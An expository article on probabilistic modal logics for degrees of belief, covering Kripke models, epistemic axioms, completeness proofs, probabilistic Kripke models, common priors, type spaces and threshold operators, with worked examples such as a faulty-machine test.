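# Probabilistic Modal Logics for Degrees of Belief

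## Possible worlds, necessity and probability

Probabilistic modal logics are formal languages for reasoning about agents' degrees of belief, including their degrees of belief about one another's. An agent may be a person, a player in a game or a process in a computer network. These logics combine two older tools, modal logic and probability theory. Modal logic deals with expressions such as "necessarily", "possibly", "knows" and "believes", which make the truth of a sentence depend on how things might be as well as on how they are. Probability theory measures uncertainty with numbers from 0 to 1. Together they give exact truth conditions for a sentence such as "Ann thinks it 90 per cent likely that Bob considers rain more likely than not", and exact rules for what follows from it.

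The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents adding probability to modal logic as a minor adjustment to the usual models. The adjustment gives each world a probability distribution instead of a set of accessible worlds. This section therefore starts with the usual models.

### Worlds and accessibility

A world is a complete way things might be. It fixes a truth value for every atomic sentence, which is a sentence that the language does not break into smaller parts. Two atomic sentences, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", allow four combinations of truth values. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks, so her information is consistent with two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with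 only a hen. She knows there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, makes this precise. It has a set of worlds, a valuation that fixes which atomic sentences are true at which worlds, and for each agent i an accessibility relation, which links each world w to the worlds that i considers possible at w. Kripke's papers of 1959 and 1963 are the usual reference, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out that Stig Kanger had published a forerunner in 1957. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. The box, □_i, looks further:

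- □_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible to i from w.
- ◇_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at one or more worlds accessible to i from w.

The diamond ◇_i is the dual of the box □_i, so ◇_i φ means the same as ¬□_i ¬φ. If □_i φ means "i knows that φ", then ◇_i φ means "i considers φ possible".

Boxes can stand inside boxes, and this is how the language handles beliefs about beliefs. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, tell of Ann, who knows that a dinner is on (call this sentence m) and e-mails Bob about it. Bob has read the message, but Ann has no sign that he has. Three worlds are enough to model the situation:

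```
w1: m   <--Ann-->   w2: m   <--Bob-->   w3: not m
```

Each arrow is labelled with an agent and joins two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Every world is accessible from itself for both agents. At w1, the actual world, Bob has read the message. At w2 he has not, so he cannot rule out w3, where there is no dinner.

The formula □_A □_B m means that Ann knows that Bob knows about the dinner. To evaluate it at w1, we start with the inner formula, □_B m. At w1 Bob considers only w1 possible, and m is true there, so □_B m is true at w1. At w2 he considers w2 and w3 possible, and m is false at w3, so □_B m is false at w2. At w1 Ann considers both w1 and w2 possible, and □_B m is false at w2, so □_A □_B m is false at w1. The reverse formula, □_B □_A m, is true at w1. Ann knows m at w1 because m is true at both w1 and w2, and w1 is the only world Bob considers possible there.

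The model needs both w1 and w2, even though they agree on the only atomic sentence in the language. Merging them would create a world with a Bob-arrow to w3, where Bob would no longer know about the dinner. A world is therefore defined partly by what the agents consider possible there.

### Axioms for knowledge and belief

The epistemic reading of the box comes from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which built on work by G. H. von Wright from 1951. Hintikka preferred the term "scenarios" and called talk of possible worlds "a symptom of intellectual megalomania", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*.

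The accessibility relation determines which general principles hold for the box. Five principles matter for what follows. For each axiom, the last column of the table gives the condition that the relation must meet for the axiom to hold at every world under every assignment of truth values to the atomic sentences.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for an agent | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
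| K | □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ) | An agent that believes an implication and its "if" part believes its "then" part | None |
| D | □φ → ◇φ | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: some world is accessible from every world |
| T | □φ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | An agent that believes something believes that it believes it | Transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
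| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | An agent that does not believe something believes that it does not | Euclidean: if u and v are both accessible from w, then v is accessible from u |

An axiom holds exactly when the accessibility relation meets the corresponding condition. For axiom 4, if the relation is transitive and □φ is true at w, then any world two steps from w is also one step away, so φ is true there and □□φ is true at w. For the converse, let an atomic sentence p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then □p is true at w. If axiom 4 holds, □□p is also true at w, so p is true at every world two steps away, which means that each of those worlds is accessible from w directly. The same choice of p shows that T requires the relation to be reflexive. Since □p is true at w, T implies that p is true at w, so w is accessible from itself.

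For axiom 5, if □φ fails at w, then φ is false at some world v accessible from w. In a Euclidean model, v is also accessible from every world accessible from w, so □φ fails at all of those worlds too. Axiom D excludes the degenerate case of a world with no accessible worlds, where every boxed sentence is vacuously true, even a boxed contradiction.

Baltag and Renne (2016), in *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give KD45 as the traditional logic of belief and S5 as the traditional logic of knowledge. KD45 consists of K, D, 4 and 5, while S5 has the stronger axiom T in place of D. In an S5 model, the accessibility relation divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. KD45 allows false beliefs. Suppose there are two worlds, one dry and one rainy, and at both the agent considers only the rainy world possible. The relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean,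 as KD45 requires, and at the dry world the agent falsely believes that it is raining.

Hintikka did not adopt this pairing, since he accepted 4 but rejected 5. On his account, a state in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to the agent's present state, but not vice versa, so the relation is not symmetric. The chapter *Epistemic logic* (2009) therefore reads his logic of knowledge as S4 (K, T and 4). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more carefully describes S4 for knowledge and KD4 for belief as only the nearest standard systems, because his models were not Kripke models. The practice of using S5 and KD45 comes more from later work, such as the 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

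All these principles are idealisations. Axiom 5 is the most doubtful as a description of people, because someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is, and hardly knows that she does not know. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has also argued against 4 for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation. Even K is demanding. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe that, under K, an agent that knows today's date and the rules of the calendar must also know which day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Using probabilities does not remove it, because any probability function gives every tautology probability 1 and gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, however hard the equivalence is to see.

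### Soundness and completeness

One can also specify a logic without models, by listing axioms and rules of proof. A normal modal logic contains the tautologies of propositional logic, axiom K, and two rules. Modus ponens derives ψ from φ and φ→ψ. Necessitation derives □φ from φ, but only when φ is already provable, since a sentence can be true without anyone believing it. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For instance, to prove □(φ∧ψ)→□φ, one starts from the tautology (φ∧ψ)→φ, applies necessitation to get □((φ∧ψ)→φ), and then uses K and modus ponens to derive the result.

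Soundness and completeness connect proofs with models. A system is sound for a class of models if every provable formula is true at every world of every model in the class. It is complete, in the weak sense, if every formula true at all those worlds is provable. Strong completeness also requires that whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite set, be provable from that set. Soundness is usually proved by checking the axioms and rules one by one, while completeness takes more work. K with any selection of D, T, 4 and 5 is sound and complete for the Kripke models whose relations meet the matching conditions.

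The standard completeness proof starts from a formula φ that the axioms do not prove and builds a model in which φ is false at some world. A set of formulas is consistent if the axioms refute no finite part of it, and maximal consistent if adding any further formula would make it inconsistent. For every formula ψ, such a set contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ, so it can serve as a world by fixing the truth value of every formula. The canonical model takes all the maximal consistent sets as its worlds. A set Δ is accessible from a set Γ when Δ contains every ψ for which □ψ is in Γ, and an atomic sentence is true at Γ when it belongs to Γ. One then proves the Truth Lemma, which states that any formula is true at Γ exactly when it belongs to Γ. The hard step is to show that whenever □ψ is not in Γ, some set accessible from Γ contains ¬ψ. Since φ is unprovable, ¬φ is consistent and belongs to some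 maximal consistent set, so by the lemma φ is false at that world. For a logic such as S5, one must also check that the accessibility relation has the right properties.

*A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* (2019) formalises the strong form of this argument. The construction does not work for every logic, however. For example, a language may have an operator for common knowledge, which means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The infinite list of these levels implies common knowledge, but no finite part of the list does. Since a proof can use only finitely many premises, strong completeness fails here, as it will for many probabilistic logics. Logicians instead prove the weak form by building a separate finite model for each formula from that formula's parts.

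### Weights on worlds

A probability distribution μ on a finite set of worlds gives each world w a weight μ(w) of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The probability μ(φ) of a sentence φ is the total weight of the worlds at which φ is true. If φ and ψ are never true together, the probability of "φ or ψ" is μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

The conditional probability of ψ given φ is

μ(ψ | φ) = μ(φ ∧ ψ) / μ(φ), provided that μ(φ) is greater than 0.

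In effect one discards the worlds at which φ is false and rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1.

Expectation applies to any quantity X that has a numerical value at each world. It is the average of those values, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds:

E(X) = Σ μ(w) · X(w), with the sum running over all worlds w.

Probability is a special case. If X is 1 where φ is true and 0 where φ is false, then E(X) is μ(φ).

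French, Gozzard and Reynolds (2018), in *A modal aleatoric calculus for probabilistic reasoning*, use the example of a dice player who has a fair die but does not know whether it has four sides or six, and thinks the two equally likely. There are two worlds, each of weight 1/2. The chance of rolling a 1 is 1/4 at the first and 1/6 at the second, so the player's expectation for a 1 is

½ · ¼ + ½ · ⅙ = 5/24, or about 0.208.

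Now the player rolls a 1. A four-sided die produces that result more often, so the weights shift. The probability that the die has four sides becomes (½ · ¼) / (5/24) = 3/5, which leaves 2/5 for the six-sided die. The expectation for a 1 on the next roll is therefore

⅗ · ¼ + ⅖ · ⅙ = 13/60, or about 0.217.

French and colleagues print 5/24 for this second figure too, but their own definition of conditional expectation gives 13/60.

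### Doubts of different sizes

Two patients have each tested positive for an illness. Both know the test can be wrong, so each considers two worlds possible, one in which she is ill and one in which she is healthy. The first patient gives the healthy world a weight of 0.001, and the second gives it 0.5. We would ordinarily say that the first patient believes she is ill and the second is undecided.

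The box cannot express this distinction. "□ ill" is false for both patients, because each has an accessible world without the illness, and "◇ ill" and "◇ ¬ill" are true for both. Every formula of the language, however many boxes it contains, has the same truth value for both patients. This is because the truth clause for the box depends only on which worlds are accessible and what is true at them, and the patients are alike in both respects.

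One possible repair counts a world as accessible only if its weight reaches some small cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and probability also describes this definition. With a cut-off of 0.01, the first patient does believe that she is ill. But the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each world in which a particular ticket wins has a weight of 0.001. None reaches the cut-off, so no world is accessible and the agent believes every sentence, including contradictions.

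Suppose instead that the accessible worlds are all those with positive weight. Then □φ is true exactly when φ has probability 1, so the box expresses certainty and does not distinguish between lower degrees of belief. Probabilistic modal logics start from the question of what should replace "true in all accessible worlds" when those worlds carry weights. The replacement could be a test of whether the worlds where a sentence is true have enough total weight, or a number.

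## Building a model with a distribution for every agent

A probabilistic Kripke model consists of three parts:

- a set W of worlds, finite for now
- for each agent i and each world w, a probability distribution μ_i(w,·) over W
- a valuation, as in an ordinary Kripke model.

The number μ_i(w,v) is the probability that agent i gives to v when the actual world is w. Agent i's degree of belief in a sentence φ at w, written μ_i(w,φ), is the sum of μ_i(w,v) over the worlds v at which φ is true. The degree of belief can differ from world to world because the distribution can, so other agents can be uncertain about it just as they can be uncertain about the weather.

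An agent's distributions form a matrix with one row for each world. Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, gives this example for a single agent:

```
       w1    w2    w3    w4
w1     0     0.4   0.6   0
w2     0.4   0     0.6   0
w3     0     0     0.1   0.9
w4     0     0     0     1
```

Let p be true only at w1 and w3. At w1 the agent gives positive weight only to w2 and w3, so its degree of belief in p is 0.6, the weight of w3. Its degree of belief in p is 1 at w2 and 0.1 at w3. So at w1 the agent gives probability zero both to the actual world and to having its actual degree of belief in p. The definition allows this, and it is harmless under a second reading of such models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which i is an action, such as pressing a button on a machine, and row w gives the chances of the machine's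 next state. When modeling degrees of belief, most model builders add conditions that exclude it.

The definition alone makes the strong assumption that every agent's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms at every world, because every row is a probability distribution. Campbell-Moore (2016) points out in *Self-Referential Probability* that every agent is therefore certain that the others obey the axioms too, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on.

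### The machine test

A model builder can write down the rows one by one. When the agents share their background assumptions and differ only in what they have observed, it is easier to assign each world a weight once and calculate the rows from those weights.

Suppose that a machine is faulty with probability 0.2. A test is positive with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is not. Alice sees the result of the test. Bob does not, but he knows that she has seen it. With the atomic sentences "fault" and "positive", there are four worlds:

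| World | Machine | Test result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | faulty | positive | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| w2 | faulty | negative | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| w3 | sound | positive | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| w4 | sound | negative | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

An agent's information cell at w, C_i(w), is the set of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart from w. Alice can tell a positive result from a negative one and nothing more, so her cells are {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. Bob has a single cell that contains all four worlds. To get an agent's distribution at w, one conditions the weights on the agent's cell:

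μ_i(w,v) = weight(v) / Σ weight(u) if v is in C_i(w), and 0 otherwise, with the sum running over all u in C_i(w).

Shirazi and Amir use this formula in *Probabilistic Modal Logic* (2007), a paper mainly about algorithms for evaluating formulas. For Alice's cell {w1, w3} the sum is 0.26, and for {w2, w4} it is 0.74. The rows are:

| Distribution | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at w1 and w3 | 9/13 | 0 | 4/13 | 0 |
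| Alice at w2 and w4 | 0 | 1/37 | 0 | 36/37 |
| Bob at every world | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

After a positive result, Alice's degree of belief in the fault is 0.18/0.26 = 9/13, or about 0.69. After a negative result it is 0.02/0.74 = 1/37, or about 0.03. Bob's is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2 at every world.

We can also use the same table to compute beliefs about beliefs. Alice thinks a fault more likely than not only at w1 and w3, where her degree of belief in it is 9/13. Bob's probability that she thinks this is the total he gives those two worlds, 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. Alice is certain that Bob's degree of belief in the fault is 0.2, because it is 0.2 at every world she considers possible.

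The weights do not have to add up to 1. *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified* (van Eijck and Schwarzentruber, 2014) uses lotteries, which give every world a positive rational number. The only restriction is that the numbers in each information cell have a finite sum. In the machine test, the lottery 9, 1, 4, 36 produces the same distributions as the weights above, because dividing each number by its cell's total removes the scale. Each agent may have its own lottery, or all may share one.

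When distributions are calculated this way, the actual world always lies in the agent's own cell and has positive weight, so an agent can never be certain of something false. This is why van Eijck and Schwarzentruber can define knowledge as probability 1. To model Bob as wrongly certain that the machine is sound, one has to write his rows directly, with all their weight on w3 and w4 even at the worlds where the machine is faulty.

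### Leaving out worlds

A model with one world for each state of the machine is inadequate, even though Bob cares only about whether the machine is faulty. With weight 0.2 on F and 0.8 on S, the model gives Bob the right degree of belief in the fault, but it allows Alice only one distribution at each world.

Suppose we give Alice a degree of belief in the fault of 9/13 at F and 1/37 at S. Bob's probability that Alice suspects a fault is now 0.2, but it should be 0.26. He is also certain that she suspects a fault exactly when there is one, because the model has no worlds for a false alarm or a missed fault. The model also wrongly makes Alice unsure of her own degree of belief, because at F she gives a probability of 4/13 to S, where her degree of belief is 1/37 instead of 9/13.

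If we require Alice to be certain of her own degrees of belief, the two-world model fails in another way. At F she is unsure about the machine and gives S positive probability, so her distribution at S must be the same as at F. Since Alice has the same distribution in both worlds, Bob gives every sentence about her degree of belief a probability of 0 or 1. When an agent who ought to be unsure about another's beliefs is certain of them, the model usually has too few worlds. It needs a separate world for each combination of facts and beliefs that some agent considers possible.

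As in the example of Ann's e-mail to Bob, some of these worlds may agree on every atomic sentence. Campbell-Moore describes a coin toss whose result Suzanne has not heard. She thinks it equally likely that Ed has heard it and that he has not. The model therefore needs two heads worlds and two tails worlds. Suzanne gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. Ed is certain of the result at one heads world and one tails world, and at the other two he gives heads and tails 1/2 each. (The labels in the printed diagram have the two agents the other way round.)

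The model of the machine test grows in the same way. If Bob thinks Alice had only a 50 per cent chance of looking at the result, the model keeps the original four worlds at half their weight and adds a copy of each in which she did not look, making eight worlds. The four copies form a single cell for Alice, in which her degree of belief in the fault is 0.2. Bob now gives probability 0.13 to her degree of belief being 9/13, 0.37 to its being 1/37, and 0.5 to its being 0.2.

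### Improbable and impossible worlds

In the models so far, an agent considers a world possible exactly when it gives that world positive probability. Guallart defines accessibility this way and remarks that the relation is then redundant, since the distribution determines it. Heifetz and Mongin (1998), in *The Modal Logic of Probability*, call a Kripke structure an impoverished probability structure because it keeps only the support of each distribution, which in a finite model is the set of worlds with positive probability. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so at least one world is always accessible and axiom D holds.

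Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, keep an accessibility relation for each agent and add a separate probability assignment instead of making this identification. The box expresses knowledge and the probabilities express degrees of belief, so what an agent knows need not match what it assigns probability 1.

One reason to separate accessibility from probability is that an agent may have no probability for some things it is unsure about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer picks a bit, 0 or 1, by an unknown method. If the bit is 0, someone tosses a fair coin. If it is 1, the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. There are four worlds, one for each combination of bit and toss, and all of them are accessible from one another. At the two worlds where the bit is 0, the distribution gives heads and tails 1/2 each and leaves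 out the other two worlds. At the two worlds where the bit is 1, it gives heads 2/3 and tails 1/3. So at a world where the bit is 0, the agent does not know that the probability of heads is 1/2, but considers it possible.

The distribution in this model gives the probabilities the agent would have if someone told it the bit, which are not quite its degrees of belief. For example, when the bit is 0, the sentence "the bit is 0" has probability 1, although the agent has no idea whether it is true. Those who think that a rational agent has a degree of belief in everything would replace the accessibility relation with a weight x for the bit being 1, which would make the probability of heads 1/2 + x/6. Keeping the relation separate lets a modeller leave x unspecified.

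Infinite sets of worlds are another reason to include a separate accessibility relation. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every toss could land heads, so the all-heads sequence is an accessible world, but its probability is zero. An agent can therefore give probability 1 to "at least one toss lands tails" without knowing it. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber avoid such cases by allowing only finite or countable sets of worlds, all with positive weight. In finite models where agents assign a probability to everything they are uncertain about, the support is enough, and a separate relation only adds work. The relation is useful when agents have no probability for some uncertainties or when an event of probability zero could still happen.

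### What the conditions assume about agents

If the accessibility relation and the distributions are defined separately, an agent could give a high probability to a world that it knows is not actual. Fagin and Halpern therefore studied several conditions that restrict how the two are related. These conditions refer to the sample space of agent i at w, the set of worlds that the distribution covers. In the machine test, the sample space is the agent's information cell, and in the bit-and-coin example it is the pair of worlds with the same bit.

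| Condition | Requirement | Machine test | Bit and coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The sample space contains only accessible worlds | Met | Met |
| Uniformity | The agent has the same distribution at every world in its sample space | Met | Met |
| State-determined probability | The agent has the same distribution at every accessible world | Met | Not met |
| Objectivity | All agents have the same distribution at each world | Not met | Only one agent |

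Consistency is the least controversial of these. It guarantees that an agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it knows, since a sentence true at every accessible world is true throughout the sample space. Linglib, a library of computer-checked proofs about language, includes a proof of this in *Knowledge-Probability Structures*.

Uniformity and state-determined probability both concern what agents know about themselves. Under state-determined probability, an agent has the same distribution at every accessible world, so it knows what its distribution is. Together with consistency, this implies uniformity, because every world in the sample space is then accessible. The converse fails in the bit-and-coin example, where the distribution is the same at all worlds with the same bit but changes with the bit. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) explains that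 the stronger condition suits situations where no nonprobabilistic choice, such as the choice of the bit, affects the probabilities. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, which generalises these structures from probability to other measures of plausibility, warns against imposing the condition everywhere, since one may want an agent to consider several measures possible.

If accessibility is simply positive probability, the two conditions are equivalent, and both amount to introspection. Introspection requires an agent to be certain of its own distribution:

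μ_i(w, {v : μ_i(v,·) = μ_i(w,·)}) = 1 for every world w.

Guallart's matrix violates this assumption, but every model calculated from weights on information cells satisfies it, because all the worlds in a cell have the same row. The assumption is strong for people, who can often say that they are fairly confident of something but not whether their confidence is 0.7 or 0.75.

Objectivity fits cases where the probabilities are public facts, such as the odds of a lottery whose rules everyone knows. It fails in the machine test, where Alice and Bob have different distributions at every world. A weaker assumption is that the agents have a common prior, which means that conditioning a single probability distribution on each agent's information cells yields all of their distributions. The four weights in the table are a common prior for Alice and Bob, whose degrees of belief in the fault differ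 only because Alice has seen the result. Linglib explains objectivity as the idea that agents' probabilities differ only because of their information, not their priors, but that description fits the common prior assumption instead.

Introspection does not guarantee a common prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two players, each certain of their own strategy and unsure of the other's. Player a chooses p or not-p, and player b chooses q or not-q. If a plays p, a gives q and not-q probability 1/2 each, and if a plays not-p, a gives them 1/3 and 2/3. If b plays q, b gives p and not-p probability 1/2 each, and if b plays not-q, b gives them 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose a common prior gives weight 1 to the world where p and q are both true. Then a's distribution requires weight 1 for the world with p and not-q, and b's requires weight 1 for the world with not-p and q. But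 a's distribution also requires weight 2 for the world with not-p and not-q, while b's requires weight 3, so no single set of weights can produce both players' beliefs.

Robert Aumann proved in his 1976 agreement theorem that if agents have a common prior and their degrees of belief in a sentence are common knowledge, then those degrees of belief are equal. Pacuit and Sack, in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, introduce the subject with two scientists who agree that the true state is one of seven and then perform an experiment. The machine test is consistent with the theorem. At w1 Alice's degree of belief in the fault is 9/13 and Bob's is 0.2, but these are not common knowledge because Bob does not know Alice's.

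Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber examine a pair of agents who disagree openly. Neither agent can tell the model's two worlds apart, and p is true at only one of them. Agent a gives p probability 1/2, agent b gives it 1/3, and both facts are common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, they have no common prior. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber prove directly that no finite model with a single lottery makes the same formulas true. In such a model, the worlds with p would have the same total weight as the worlds without it in each of a's cells, and therefore overall. In each of b's cells, the worlds without p would have twice the total weight of the worlds with p, and therefore overall too. Both can hold only if all the weights are zero, which the definition of a lottery forbids.

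They also prove that every model with separate lotteries has an equivalent with a single lottery, as long as infinite models are allowed. Their construction unfolds the two worlds into an endless tree of copies and adjusts the weight of each new copy to suit the agent whose cell it joins. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber suggest that this gives a way to define objective, or at least intersubjective, probability from subjective probabilities. But in this example the weights in the tree add up to infinity, so they do not form a probability distribution, and the agents still have no common prior in the ordinary sense. The modeller still has to defend, case by case, the assumption that the agents' differences in opinion always come from differences in information.

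### Type spaces and infinite models

Economists arrived at nearly the same structure from game theory. In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi published a way to analyse games whose players lack information about one another, such as one another's payoffs. In a type space, each world (economists say "state") fixes the objective facts of the game and a type for each player. A type is a probability distribution over the worlds. In the machine test, Alice has two types, one for each test result, and Bob has one.

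The definition looks circular because the worlds determine what the players believe, and those beliefs are about the worlds. Heifetz and Mongin (2001) explain in *Probability Logic for Type Spaces* that one can separate the beliefs into levels. The first level contains each player's beliefs about the objective facts, the second contains their beliefs about the others' first-level beliefs, and so on. Bob's probability of 0.2 for the fault belongs to the first level, and his probability of 0.26 that Alice's degree of belief is 9/13 belongs to the second. A type space represents all the levels in one set of worlds.

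Heifetz and Mongin use "type space" broadly and reserve "Harsanyi type space" for type spaces in which each player is certain of their own type. Here, "type space" always includes that condition, which is again the introspection condition.

Game theorists often need infinitely many worlds, for instance when a payoff can be any number between 0 and 1. Giving each world a weight is then no longer enough to define a distribution, because every world may have probability zero. A probability measure instead assigns probabilities to sets of worlds. Under the usual rule of countable additivity, the probability of a countable union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. But no countably additive measure that spreads probability evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 can assign a probability to every subset of it. The modeller therefore chooses a σ-algebra, which is a family of sets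 closed under complements and countable unions, and assigns probabilities only to the sets in it.

An agent's degree of belief in φ is the probability the agent assigns to the set of worlds where φ is true. If that set is not measurable, the agent has no degree of belief in φ, and formulas about that degree of belief have no truth value.

A type space avoids the problem by requiring certain sets to be measurable. The set of worlds at which an atomic sentence is true must be measurable. For every measurable set E and every rational number r, the set of worlds at which agent i gives E a probability of at least r must also be measurable. It follows, by working up from a formula's parts, that the set of worlds at which any formula is true is measurable. The first requirement covers atomic sentences, "not" and "and" correspond to complements and intersections of measurable sets, and the second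 requirement covers formulas about degrees of belief. Finite models in which every set of worlds has a probability satisfy both requirements trivially.

Another solution is to keep the non-measurable sets and approximate them from inside. The inner measure of a set A is the largest probability that its measurable subsets guarantee:

μ_*(A) = sup { μ(B) : B is measurable and B ⊆ A }.

Here "sup" is the least upper bound. A modified version of the machine test shows how this works even with four worlds. Suppose Bob knows only that 26 per cent of tests are positive, and nothing about how often machines are faulty. The measurable sets are then {w1, w3} with probability 0.26, {w2, w4} with probability 0.74, the whole set and the empty set. "Fault" is true at w1 and w2. The only measurable subset of {w1, w2} is the empty set, so the inner measure of "fault" is 0. The inner measure of "not fault"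 is 0 for the same reason. "Fault or positive" is true at {w1, w2, w3}, whose largest measurable subset is {w1, w3}, so its inner measure is 0.26.

The inner measures of "fault" and "not fault", which are lower bounds on their probabilities, add up to 0, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, 1988) shows that allowing non-measurable sentences corresponds precisely to replacing probability functions with Dempster–Shafer belief functions, an earlier generalisation of probability for incomplete evidence. An agent with a belief function can think a fault at least 10 per cent likely without having an exact probability for it. In a probabilistic Kripke model as defined above, the agent always has an exact probability.

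Campbell-Moore instead gives up countable additivity. If probabilities only have to add up over finitely many non-overlapping sets, one can extend any such measure to every subset of W, so every sentence has a probability. She notes that some authors, including Bruno de Finetti, rejected countable additivity for degrees of belief because it rules out a uniform distribution over the natural numbers. But some results about type spaces no longer hold with finite additivity alone. In particular, there is no universal type space, into which one can embed every other, as there is with countable additivity.

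In an infinite model, an agent can also give probability 1 to a false sentence even when the actual world is in the support of the agent's distribution. The support of a measure on an interval is usually defined as the smallest closed set with probability 1. Heifetz and Mongin credit Martin Meier with an example in which the worlds are the numbers from 0 to 1 and φ is true at all of them except 1/2. At the world 1/2, the agent's distribution is uniform, so its support is the whole interval, including 1/2. The agent gives φ probability 1 because a single point has probability zero, yet φ is false at 1/2. This cannot happen in a finite model, because every world in the support has positive probability, so a sentence with probability 1 must be true at all of them.

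## Asking whether a degree of belief passes a threshold

One replacement for "true at all accessible worlds" is a test of total weight. The threshold operator B_i≥r comes in one version for each agent i and each rational number r from 0 to 1. Its truth clause is:

- B_i≥r φ is true at w if and only if μ_i(w,φ) ≥ r.

A threshold formula is about a probability, but it is true or false at each world, so it can appear inside another threshold formula. In the machine test, Bob gives probability 0.26 to the worlds where Alice thinks a fault more likely than not, so the formula B_Bob≥0.25 B_Alice≥0.5 fault is true.

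The other comparisons can be written using "at least r" and negation. "Less than r" is ¬B_i≥r φ. "At most r" is B_i≥(1−r) ¬φ, because the probability of ¬φ is 1 minus that of φ. "Exactly r" is the conjunction of "at least r" and "at most r".

### Comparing probabilities with one another

A threshold formula compares a probability with a fixed number. "φ is twice as likely as ψ" compares two probabilities, whatever their values. To express it, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo used a richer language, with terms P_i(φ) for agent i's probability and formulas of the form

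a₁·P_i(φ₁) + … + aₙ·P_i(φₙ) ≥ b,

where the a's and b are rational numbers. "φ is twice as likely as ψ" becomes the conjunction of P_i(φ) − 2P_i(ψ) ≥ 0 and 2P_i(ψ) − P_i(φ) ≥ 0. Conditional probabilities fit too. If ψ has positive probability, then φ has a probability of at least q given ψ exactly when P_i(φ∧ψ) − q·P_i(ψ) ≥ 0. Statistical independence does not fit, because it requires multiplying two probabilities. In the version that van Eijck and Schwarzentruber use, all the terms of an inequality belong to the same agent, so there is no direct way to write "Alice thinks a fault more likely than Bob does".

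The richer language does not distinguish more models. If every threshold formula has the same truth value in two models, then each sentence has the same probability in both, because a probability is determined by which rational numbers it reaches. Every linear inequality therefore also has the same truth value in both. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demey and Sack proved that no single threshold formula is equivalent to P(p) ≥ P(q). For any threshold formula, we can choose a distribution that makes p and q equally likely and gives no sentence a probability exactly at one of the formula's thresholds, except sentences whose probability is 0 or 1 under every distribution. Moving a small enough weight from a world where only p is true to a world where only q is true then makes P(p) ≥ P(q) false, but no probability crosses a threshold, so the threshold formula keeps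 its truth value.

### Certainty as a box

When r = 1, the operator expresses certainty and obeys the laws of a normal modal logic. Axiom K holds because ψ can be false only where φ→ψ or φ is false, so if both of those have probability 1, ψ does too. Axiom D holds because φ and ¬φ cannot both have probability 1. Necessitation holds because a provable sentence is true at every world, so it has probability 1.

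Axioms 4 and 5 depend on introspection, the condition that an agent is certain of its own distribution. Under this condition, the agent's degree of belief in φ is the same at almost all the worlds it considers, in the sense that the exceptions have probability zero. So for every r:

- B_i≥r φ → B_i≥1 B_i≥r φ
- ¬B_i≥r φ → B_i≥1 ¬B_i≥r φ

Setting r = 1 gives axioms 4 and 5, which can fail without introspection. In Guallart's four-world matrix, the agent at w1 is not certain of p but gives weight 0.4 to w2, where it is certain of p. The agent at w1 is therefore not certain that it lacks certainty about p, so axiom 5 is false at w1.

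In general, certainty obeys no further modal laws. *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents* (de Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek, 2007) studies a single agent with the same distribution at every world. It proves that a formula whose only modal operator is certainty is provable in its logic exactly when it is provable in KD45. *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2024) obtains KD45 for many agents. Its logic represents an agent's state as a set of distributions, so the agent need not have an exact degree of belief in everything. Axiom T holds in a finite model if the distribution at each world gives that world positive probability. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) adopts this condition, and certainty in its models obeys S5.

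In a finite or countable model, a formula is certain exactly when it is true at every world with positive weight, so certainty coincides with the box over the support. This holds because a set of worlds has total weight zero exactly when each world in it has weight zero.

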